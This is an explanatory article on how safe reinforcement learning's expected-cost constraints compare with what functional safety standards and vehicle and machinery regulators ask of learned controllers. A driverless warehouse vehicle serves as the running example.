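# Average-cost safety metrics in reinforcement learning and what safety certifiers require

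## Two ways to say that a controller is safe

Safe reinforcement learning trains a control program (a "learned controller") by trial and error while trying to limit its unsafe behaviour. Most of the field measures safety as an average. The designer assigns a "cost" to each unsafe moment and calls the controller safe if the total cost of a run, averaged over many runs, stays under a set limit. Safety engineers, and the bodies that check their work, list the particular ways in which a machine could hurt someone and ask for evidence about each. A company that wants to put a learned controller into a car or a factory has to get from an average cost to evidence about each of these dangers.

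### A vehicle that learns its speed

For example, a driverless vehicle might carry pallets across a warehouse where people also walk. Another program picks the route, and the learned controller only sets the speed. Ten times a second, the controller receives a *state*, which consists of the vehicle's position and speed, the weight of the load, and the distance to the nearest person its sensors have detected. It then outputs an *action*, which is to speed up, hold its speed or brake. The *policy*, written π, is the function that maps each state to a probability for each action. Here the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

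One trip from shelf to loading dock is an *episode*. If it lasts 100 seconds, it has 1,000 steps. After each step, the training program gives a *reward*, such as one point per metre of progress. The vehicle makes many trips, usually in simulation, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the average total reward per episode.

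If the reward includes nothing else, training produces a fast vehicle that frightens warehouse staff. The designer can subtract points for passing close to people, but must then decide how many metres of progress should offset one close pass. If the penalty is too small, the vehicle speeds past people, and if it is too large, the vehicle learns to stay parked. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes this tuning as tedious manual work that gets worse when safety and performance conflict.

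### The budget on average cost

The usual way out is to keep reward and safety in separate accounts. A *Markov decision process* is the mathematical name for the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function and a limit. For the warehouse vehicle, let the cost be 1 at every step in which it moves faster than 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and 0 at every other step. The constraint is then

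E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the policy chose there, and c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of that step. The sign Σ adds the costs over all the steps of one trip. E takes the average of that total over all the trips the policy might make, given the chances in the traffic, in the starting position and in the policy's own choices. The number d is the budget. With d = 25, the vehicle may spend 25 steps, or two and a half seconds, per trip going too fast near people, on average. Among all policies that meet this expected-cost constraint, training looks for the one with the most reward.

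Research papers often use a sum that gives later costs less weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, so that an endless run still has a finite total. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a close pass half a minute into the trip counts for about a twentieth of the same close pass at the start. This discounting is mathematically convenient but makes little sense as a measure of danger to a pedestrian, so the example here uses the plain sum.

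The standard treatment of the framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low loss and high throughput, and one chapter covers the control of a queue with a single server. These problems arise in telecommunication networks, where an operator sends voice calls and file transfers over the same lines and wants the files to move quickly while the average delay of the calls stays within bounds. Limiting an average makes sense there because the network carries millions of packets, one late packet does almost no harm, and a second of short delays makes up for a second of long ones.

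Altman's theory also shows that a policy can satisfy a limit on average cost while often exceeding that limit on individual trips. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a finite problem with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy, which may have to act at random to meet the limit exactly. If one speed policy has a cost of 50 per trip and a slower one has a cost of zero, choosing between them by coin toss before each trip gives an average of 25. This satisfies a limit of 25, although half of all trips have twice that cost.

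### Why it suited neural networks

Linear programming needs a list of all the states, and a vehicle with cameras has too many to list. Researchers instead train such controllers with *policy-gradient* methods, which run the current policy, record what happens, and estimate from the recordings which small change to the network would raise the average reward. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, with c in place of the reward, so the same recordings and estimators work for both. A *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of any unsafe event during a run, is harder to train for this way. If the chance of hitting anyone on a trip must be below one in a million, ten thousand simulated trips may well contain no hit at all, so the recordings give very little information about how to lower that probability.

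The simplest method trains on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty weight. After each batch, the algorithm changes λ by a small multiple of the average cost minus the limit d. If the vehicle averages 40 against a limit of 25, the penalty for unsafe steps rises. If it averages 10, the penalty falls and the vehicle speeds up again. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty because the limit determines it, but the method encourages the controller to use any remaining allowance to gain more reward.

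Constrained Policy Optimization was more ambitious. Achiam and colleagues had in mind things like a factory robot arm that could injure people nearby while it was still learning, and they wanted every intermediate policy to respect the limit, not only the last one. Their algorithm allows only small changes to the policy at each update, so that costs recorded under the old policy remain a fair guide to the new one. What they proved is near-satisfaction. After an update the expected discounted cost is at most

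d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's next action shifts the expected future cost. Put in γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 and the second term comes to about 1,400 times ε. If ε is only 0.1, the theorem allows an overshoot of 140, whereas a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting. With those values the bound excludes nothing. The better evidence for the method is experimental: in simulated locomotion tasks the trained robots did largely keep to their limits.

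In 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues called the constrained process the prevalent formalism of the field. They also list a stricter alternative, a limit that must hold at every step. They observe that this limit is hard to learn and that designers often enforce it with a separate safety filter, which checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Krasowski sorts the literature by strength of assurance into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Krasowski puts both reward penalties and expected-cost constraints in the soft group because they achieve safety "in expectation only".

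A constrained process can have any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, so a designer can treat each danger separately. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) does this for a cart that has to balance a pole, duck under an obstacle and stay on its track. Each safety requirement, such as "the pole shall never fall from the cart", has its own yes-or-no cost and limit, and the episode stops at the first violation, so each expected cost can be read as a time-discounted probability of failure. Of the formulations discussed here, this is closest to how a safety engineer would set out the problem.

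### Starting from the harm

A safety engineer given the same warehouse vehicle would start by listing hazards, the potential sources of harm. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the core of safety engineering is to identify every harm the system could cause, assess how severe and how probable each one is, and change the design until the risk falls below what society tolerates. For the vehicle, the list might begin like this.

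| Hazard | Possible harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moves fast as a person steps out of an aisle | Broken bones, crushing | Slow to 1 m/s before coming within 2 m of anyone |
| Vehicle starts to move while a worker is loading it | Crushed foot or hand | No power to the wheels while the loading gate is open |
| Vehicle brakes so sharply that the pallet slides off | Falling load strikes a bystander | Keep deceleration under a limit set for each load weight |

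Each requirement needs its own evidence. For the loading gate, a wiring diagram and a test of the switch may provide much of it. For the person in the aisle, the engineer needs to know how reliably the sensors detect people, how quickly the controller reacts and how far the vehicle travels before it slows. The first and third requirements also conflict, since a vehicle that brakes hard for a pedestrian may shed its load, and somebody has to resolve this in the design. In many industries the developer gathers all this into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

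Safety certification also uses probability, but it ties every number to a named harm. The National Academies define risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how bad it is, and reject the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. Car engineers also consider exposure and controllability. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the functional safety standard ISO 26262, defines exposure as being in a situation where a failure could be hazardous, and controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Engineers use such ratings to derive an integrity level, a grade of required rigour.

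### Three kinds of failure

Safety engineers also want to know why a machine would fail, because the cause determines which evidence is any use.

A *random hardware failure* occurs when a component breaks down, such as when a wheel-speed sensor wears out or a brake relay sticks. Nobody can predict when a given relay will stick, but a manufacturer can say how many in a million stick per year, so a failure rate describes the problem well.

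A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. For example, a programmer might confuse pounds with kilograms, so that the vehicle brakes too late whenever its load exceeds half a tonne. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), links such a failure "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove. Replacing the part with an identical one does not help. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, teaching slides based on the IEC's general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, Lundteigen and Rausand stress that the fault recurs every time its trigger is present. They add that if the trigger occurs at random, one can argue that the failures do too, which matters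 for learned controllers.

A machine can also hurt someone when every sensor meets its specification and the software runs as its programmers intended. Suppose a worker crouches behind a half-empty pallet, the network classifies the worker as cargo, and the vehicle holds its speed. This is called a *functional insufficiency*, because the intended function is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with this problem in cars, especially in systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive their surroundings. It leaves faults to ISO 26262.

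A learned policy that misjudges a scene belongs in this last group, at least in automotive terms, but the boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. A fixed network computes the same output probabilities whenever it gets the same input, so the misjudgement recurs with its trigger, much as a systematic failure does. Lundteigen and Rausand also list "unforeseen application conditions" among the causes of software faults. An engineer trained on IEC 61508 could reasonably classify the case of the crouching worker as a systematic failure. A learned controller can also fail in the other two ways, since its processor can overheat and a technician can load the wrong version of the network. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), accordingly addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors together.

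### Who does the certifying

Who decides whether a controller is safe depends on the product and where it is sold. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, though a law, a regulator or a customer's contract can make one hard to avoid. In the European Union and other places that use *type approval*, a government authority must approve a car model before the manufacturer may sell it, typically after a testing organisation called a technical service has examined it. Under *self-certification* in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards and can order a recall. The warehouse vehicle counts as machinery, not as a road vehicle. In the EU, the makers of most machines assess their own products, but some categories need an outside examiner, called a notified body. Buyers often want a certificate from an independent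 assessor even where the law does not require one. Here, "certifier" means whichever of these bodies judges conformity.

### Average cost 20, limit 25

Suppose the developer of the warehouse vehicle gives such a certifier a research paper with the result "average cost 20, limit 25". By the standards of safe reinforcement learning, the controller passes with a margin of 5. But this result means that the vehicle spent an average of two seconds of each simulated trip going too fast near someone, which is 72 seconds an hour at 36 trips an hour.

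When the certifier checks the paper against the hazard list, it has nothing on the loading gate or the sliding pallet, because the cost never counted them. For the person in the aisle, it gives an average cost of 20, but very different vehicles could have that average. One might pass people at 1.1 metres per second for two seconds on every trip. Another might behave perfectly on 49 trips out of 50 and spend the whole of the fiftieth driving fast among the staff. The cost function assigns the same cost to 1.1 metres per second as to 4, and it does not record whether the vehicle hit anyone. The simulated sensors presumably never wore out, and the simulated workers may never have crouched behind a pallet. The researchers chose the limit of 25, and no one has argued that 25 such steps per trip is a risk the warehouse staff should accept.

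What would the developer have to add to "20 against 25" before a certifier could write anything in the first row of the table? Are there rows where no average cost, however low, would help?

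## What functional safety standards ask of cars and machines

Before a certifier can start filling in the first row of the warehouse vehicle's hazard list, someone has to determine how serious the hazard is and which kinds of failure could cause it. Functional safety standards prescribe how to do this and what evidence should follow. *Functional safety* is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault. For machines, the main standards are IEC 62061, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508, and ISO 13849-1.

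### One hazard, from rating to safety goal

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) applied ISO 26262 to the accelerator of an electric car for the US road safety regulator. It found seven hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, including uncontrolled propulsion, in which the car accelerates without the driver asking it to.

The team drew up 69 operational situations and graded the hazards in them. One situation is driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with good visibility and a good road. The team graded uncontrolled propulsion as follows:

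- *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, measures how often a car is in the situation. This one takes up more than 10% of average operating time, so it gets E4.
- *Severity*, from S0 to S3, measures the harm if a crash follows. The car would hit the one in front or leave the road, with more than a 10% chance of injuries in the top two grades of the medical injury scale. That is S3.
- *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, measures whether the people involved could still prevent the harm. The driver would brake, but at this speed a rear-wheel-drive car is hard to control. That is C3.

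A table in the standard converts the three grades into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) shows that the level depends on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Here 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the result is ASIL D.

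Assigning the grades takes judgement. Becker and colleagues thought a front-wheel-drive car would be easier to control and deserved C2, which would have lowered the result to ASIL C, but they chose the worse case. Their analysts disagreed about the level for two of the other hazards, and they found little objective data to settle the question.

Each hazard is assigned the highest level it reaches in any situation. For example, losing power above 130 km/h on a slippery road with poor visibility was rated only ASIL B, because cars spend about 1% of their time in such conditions. The hazard was still assigned ASIL D overall because another situation was rated ASIL D. Frequent, harmless situations therefore cannot lower a hazard's rating, although they can lower an average cost.

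The exposure grade describes the traffic situation. Analysts assume the accelerator malfunctions and have not yet estimated how often this will happen. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that they even rate the system without its internal safety mechanisms. The ASIL specifies how much rigour the hazard requires, and engineers must then apply that rigour.

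Next, the engineers write a *safety goal* for each hazardous event that has an ASIL. They may merge similar goals if the merged goal keeps the highest ASIL among them. The goal for uncontrolled propulsion, rated ASIL D, is to mitigate unwanted acceleration that exceeds a certain strength for longer than a certain time. Becker and colleagues did not specify either value. They derived 202 detailed safety requirements from their goals. They also identified 20 faults that could make the computer controlling the motor command more torque than the driver requested, including a short circuit, a loose connector, corrupted software parameters and an error in the torque calculation.

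### Hardware gets a limit and software gets methods

ISO 26262 does limit a failure rate, but only for the hardware on that list. For each safety goal, engineers estimate how often random hardware failures would violate it. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, gives the limits as below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C. For ASIL B, 10⁻⁷ is only a recommendation, though people often cite it as the limit for both B and C. ASIL A has no limit. According to the chip maker Infineon, developers can choose between calculating this hourly total and evaluating each possible cause of a violation separately.

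A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows one violation in 100 million hours. If each car runs for 8,000 hours in its life, a fleet of a million cars exactly at the limit would have about 80 violations. The limit applies to one safety goal, and a violation does not necessarily injure anyone.

The hourly figure is an average. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) computes it by dividing the probability that the system fails during its lifetime by the length of that lifetime. Kleyner and Knoell (2018), in *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)*, distinguish this average from a failure rate, and the two can differ when a system has a backup. Suppose two identical channels each fail at a low rate λ, nobody repairs them, and the system works as long as one of them does. The probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². Over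 a lifetime T, the average is about λ²T per hour, but the failure rate rises to about 2λ²T by the end, so in this example an old car is at most twice as risky as the average suggests.

Safety standards set no target probabilities for software because it fails systematically and not at random, according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). ISO 26262 instead recommends methods, and more of them at higher levels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives error handling as an example. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which the software drops less important functions to keep the vital ones running. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy, in which a second, separate program does the same job, is also highly recommended. Developers must also produce written safety requirements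 for the software, verification of each unit and of the assembled program, and tests of the embedded software, according to Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

A learned controller can go through much of this, because its developer can review and test the code that runs the neural network like any other code. The network's trained weights are harder to review. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that much of what such a controller does comes from its training data and has not been explicitly specified. A reviewer can check a torque calculation against its requirement, but it is unclear what the reviewer would check in a million trained weights.

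### Controllability without a driver

The rating scheme also works less well when nobody is driving. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that controllability will generally rise to C3 once the car drives itself, since the person inside may be blind or untrained. With controllability fixed at C3, only severity and exposure affect the rating. Every hazard that could kill then gets at least ASIL A, even in the rarest situations that the table covers, and the front-wheel-drive car from the accelerator example moves up from ASIL C to ASIL D. This is cautious, but the rating doesn't account for how well a vehicle handles its own failures.

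Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) try to supply that credit in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* by splitting controllability into two measurable parts. One is *transferability*, the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving function to a fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, before a fault becomes a hazard. It has four classes, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback). To claim a class, a developer has to report the driving conditions, the type of fault, the detection and reaction delays, where the vehicle stopped, and a lower confidence limit on the success rate.

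The proposal also compares the fallback as designed with the fallback in a particular scene. If the designers claim T0 but tests with a blocked hard shoulder support only T2, the gap is two classes. The claim is then invalid for those conditions unless the developer changes the design or keeps the vehicle out of them.

The second part, *predictability*, is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to an action. Shinde and colleagues want to measure it with human observers, and they do not equate it with driving like an average person.

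Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. They offer the two measures as supplements for standards bodies to consider. They set no pass marks, which they say depend on the vehicle, the conditions and how much risk the people concerned will tolerate. They also make the existing standard seem more focused on the driver than it is. They quote its definition of controllability as concerning the reactions of "the driver", whereas Becker and colleagues and other analysts quote it as "the persons involved", which can include people outside the car. Still, transferability would replace a judgement about a driver with a success rate under stated conditions, which a developer can measure for a learned controller.

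### Dangerous behaviour without a fault

ISO 26262 barely covers cases where a learned controller misjudges a scene while all its hardware works. The scope of the standard's hardware part excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. These cases fall under ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers two kinds of insufficiency: a specification that defines the wrong behaviour, and an implementation that cannot perform well enough.

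*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the standard's chain of causes with an automated car following a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. The insufficiency is that the car's sensors cannot detect the truck's load properly. The ice is the *triggering condition*, which activates the insufficiency. The *hazardous behaviour* is that the car keeps its normal distance when it should drop back. If the ice slides off, it may hit the car and injure the people inside.

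A scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour may be known or unknown to the developer. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires the developer to make hazardous behaviour less probable in known scenarios and to show through verification and validation that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. The worker crouching behind a half-empty pallet is an unknown scenario until somebody thinks of it or a vehicle encounters it. Engineers can then stage it with a dummy and test it repeatedly. For scenarios that remain unknown, the standard recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests.

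ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. A hazard needs an *acceptance criterion*, a statement of how much remaining risk is tolerable, only if it could cause harm and people could not generally control it. Putze and colleagues regard this as a step back from ISO 26262, since it leaves out exposure and reduces graded severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions. They find no justification in the standard for the change.

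The criterion can be in words or in numbers. Putze and colleagues went through the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and validation, and found that none of them requires a developer to quantify risk. Yet the standard's examples of ways to justify a criterion lean heavily towards numbers:

- the new system is at least as safe as the existing one (known by the French abbreviation GAMAB);
- it prevents more harm than it causes (a positive risk balance);
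- its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP);
- it adds no more than a small amount to people's natural risk of death (minimal endogenous mortality).

A numerical criterion can cover more than one hazard. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class, which the developer divides among the hazardous behaviours. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) likewise starts from global criteria and breaks them down by scenario class. It includes hazards that ISO 26262 would leave to ordinary quality management.

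### From crash statistics to a test distance

To show that a vehicle meets a criterion, the developer derives a *validation target*, such as a distance the vehicle must drive without a certain event. An annex to ISO 21448 derives one for automatic emergency braking, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The numbers here are illustrative.

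The hazardous behaviour is braking hard for a nonexistent obstacle, causing the car behind to hit the vehicle. The benchmark is human driving. Suppose drivers in a country cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 rear-end crashes that injure someone. That is one crash per 5 million kilometres, so the acceptance criterion A is 2 × 10⁻⁷ such crashes per kilometre.

Most false braking hurts nobody. Suppose that another car is close behind in 20% of cases, that its driver fails to avoid a crash in 10% of those, and that half of the crashes injure someone. The tolerable rate R of false braking is then higher than A:

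R = A / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre

This allows one false braking per 50,000 kilometres. If such events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the probability of driving τ kilometres without any is e^(−Rτ). The developer wants this probability to be at most 5% for a system that is no better than the limit, and solves for τ:

τ = −ln(0.05) / R ≈ 3 / (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 150,000 kilometres

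The validation target is 150,000 kilometres without a false braking. A system that brakes falsely more often than the criterion allows would have less than a 5% chance of passing. If the developer had treated every false braking as an injury, the target would have been 15 million kilometres. The three percentages shorten the test by a factor of a hundred, and a developer and a certifier would mostly argue about them.

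If the system brakes falsely at kilometre 149,000, it fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues note that the developer cannot then simply extend the test, because that would give bad systems extra chances to pass. A budget on average cost is less strict, since good trips can offset bad ones.

Putze and colleagues object that the standard's version of this calculation considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm. If ten behaviours shared the criterion equally, each would get a tenth of it, and the test for false braking would grow to 1.5 million kilometres. They also object that the calculation takes the percentages from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. In their ice example, a car that prefers motorways will follow more trucks. This objection is serious for a learned controller. If retraining makes the car brake more sharply, and the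 driver behind now fails to react in time in 20% of cases, the tolerable rate halves and the test distance doubles, even though the developer has not changed the part that detects obstacles. After retraining, every term needs new evidence or an argument that the change did not affect it.

Betschinske and colleagues call the quantity in such a criterion *macroscopic* risk, meaning the average risk that a technology poses to society. So a safety case can also rest on an average, but this one measures a specific harm per kilometre of real traffic and is compared with a benchmark that outsiders can dispute. Putze and colleagues quote a further condition from the standard, that no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A car that was safer than human drivers overall but regularly failed to detect wheelchair users would not meet this condition.

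### Failure bands for machinery

The warehouse vehicle is a machine, so its developer would consult the machinery standards. These assign a number to each *safety function*, such as "slow to 1 m/s before coming within 2 m of anyone". IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | IEC 62061 | ISO 13849-1 |
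|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none | none |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | none | PL a |

The hourly figure is abbreviated PFH, which originally stood for "probability of failure per hour". *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) criticised IEC 61508 for calling the figure a probability while treating it sometimes as a frequency and sometimes as a failure rate. Unlike a probability, which has no unit, a frequency is a number per hour and can exceed 1. The 2010 edition of the standard defines PFH as the average frequency of a dangerous failure of the safety function over a given period. At 10⁻⁷ per hour the distinction hardly changes the arithmetic, but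 it matters when comparing PFH with the probability of an unsafe event during a trip.

IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions that a plant rarely needs. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists that scale's levels, which run from roughly one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. The warehouse vehicle meets people many times an hour, so the hourly scale applies.

*When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, from the Association for Advancing Automation, explains that machinery engineers choose the band by considering how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. If a vehicle could crush someone in an aisle where people walk all day, the injury is serious and the exposure frequent, so ISO 13849-1 requires PL d if a worker could usually step aside and PL e otherwise. PL d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At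 the upper edge of that band, a hundred vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year would have one such failure every two years. The failure would injure someone only if a person stepped out while the function was not working.

The paper with an average cost of 20 reported 720 unsafe steps per hour. This rate can't be compared with the band's 10⁻⁶, because the calculation behind the band covers hardware failures, while the 720 steps come from a program running exactly as trained. But if the learned controller is supposed to be the safety function, it violates its own specification for two seconds on an average trip, and no hardware failure rate, however low, can make up for that.

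The loading-gate row of the hazard list does not use average cost. A switch and a relay can cut the power whatever the network has learned, so the developer needs only the wiring diagram, the test, and failure data for the switch and relay.

Integrity levels do not carry over from one field to another. The Association for Advancing Automation warns that ASIL D has no direct equivalent among the machinery levels, because the schemes differ in how engineers derive the levels and in their requirements for design and validation. Comparing hourly failure rates alone would put ASIL D in the same band as SIL 4. The association also cautions that a sensor suited to a machine moving at 2 m/s is not fit for a vehicle moving at 67 m/s.

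### Do certifiers want a probability for each hazard?

Writers on learned controllers often assume that ISO 26262 defines its integrity levels by rates. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) states that the levels are defined by expected hazardous events per unit of time. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* puts ASIL A at about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, although the standard sets no hourly limit for that level.

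The description fits civil aircraft best. Putze and colleagues note that aviation engineers sort failure conditions of the whole aircraft by severity and set a numerical target for each condition rated "major" or worse. The target for catastrophic conditions is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Safety standards for cars and machines only sometimes set a separate numerical target for each hazard. For car hardware, ISO 26262 gives a target for each safety goal at the higher integrity levels, but one goal may combine several hazardous events, and the developer can choose the standard's other method instead. The target covers only random hardware failures, so it doesn't apply to software. Under ISO 21448, the developer chooses a criterion, which may have no number, a number for one hazardous behaviour, or a number for all crashes together, like the fatality figure in the EU's rules for automated vehicles.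 Machinery has a target for each safety function, but one function may guard against several hazards, or several functions may guard against the same one.

Functional safety standards apply their failure-rate targets only to random faults, not to systematic ones such as software errors. A developer who overlooks this could waste a lot of effort trying to prove that a neural network fails less than once in 100 million hours. Certifiers still care how often the network is wrong, however. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* points out that systematic faults also add to the real failure rate of a safety function. It proposes giving each learned component a target probability of failure and arguing from specification, testing and operation that the component meets it.

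There is a good case for that proposal. A network encounters the situations that trigger its mistakes more or less at random in traffic, so a failure probability describes those mistakes better than it describes a programming error such as confusing pounds with kilograms. But the probability holds only for the mix of situations in which it was measured. The same source concedes that where the risk is low, the target can be so easy to meet that a developer should also show that they removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable.

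### What the documents on machine learning add

Three newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, known as TR 5469, appeared in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the testing company Nemko. It describes properties, risk factors and methods for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that monitors AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

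Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, Part 1 covers the same three situations and is for use with the existing functional safety standards, so the machinery bands would stay in place. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 collects examples and was a committee draft in 2026, with comments closing on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC project listing.

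For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Salako and Muhammad say it tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components. Developers can use it as a framework for arguing that an AI-based safety system is safe, but they still need the two older standards.

The developer's work on the warehouse vehicle depends on which of the three situations in TR 5469 applies. If the learned controller is responsible for slowing down near people, the developer has to defend the network as a safety function at PL d, which raises all the difficulties with trained weights. The developer could instead fit a conventional laser scanner that overrides the network and cuts the speed to 1 m/s whenever anything comes close. The scanner, its logic and the brakes then have to meet PL d, and engineers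 have done that kind of work for decades. Hess and colleagues see this sort of supervision as a promising way to bring learned controllers under the existing standards. However, a simple scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a stack of pallets, so the vehicle will slow to 1 m/s near both.

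## What the law asks before a vehicle or machine may be sold

Governments decide whether a driverless car may be sold, so a manufacturer can follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in full and still have no right to sell one. In 2026 the United Nations, the European Union and Britain published new or draft rules for these cars. The warehouse vehicle comes under the EU's machinery law, which changes in January 2027.

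### The UN rules rest on an argument

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted two sets of rules for *automated driving systems*. In these systems, hardware and software do all of the driving. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subject under a 1998 treaty, which suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. Regulation No. 26 is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

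UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would be considered adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027.

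The central requirement is a comparison with a person. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", in the wording that Britain's Department for Transport quotes in *Automated vehicles* (2026). To show this, a manufacturer needs four things:

- *A safety management system.* These are the company's procedures for finding, tracking and fixing dangers, from design until the last vehicle leaves the road. Auditors check them.
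- *A safety case.* Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls this the "center of gravity" of the rules.
- *Credible tests.* The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and has to show how far its simulator can be trusted. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will also audit whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.
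- *Reporting after sale.* The manufacturer notifies the authorities promptly of critical occurrences and reports wider trends periodically. Each vehicle carries a data recorder.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The session report is on the *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

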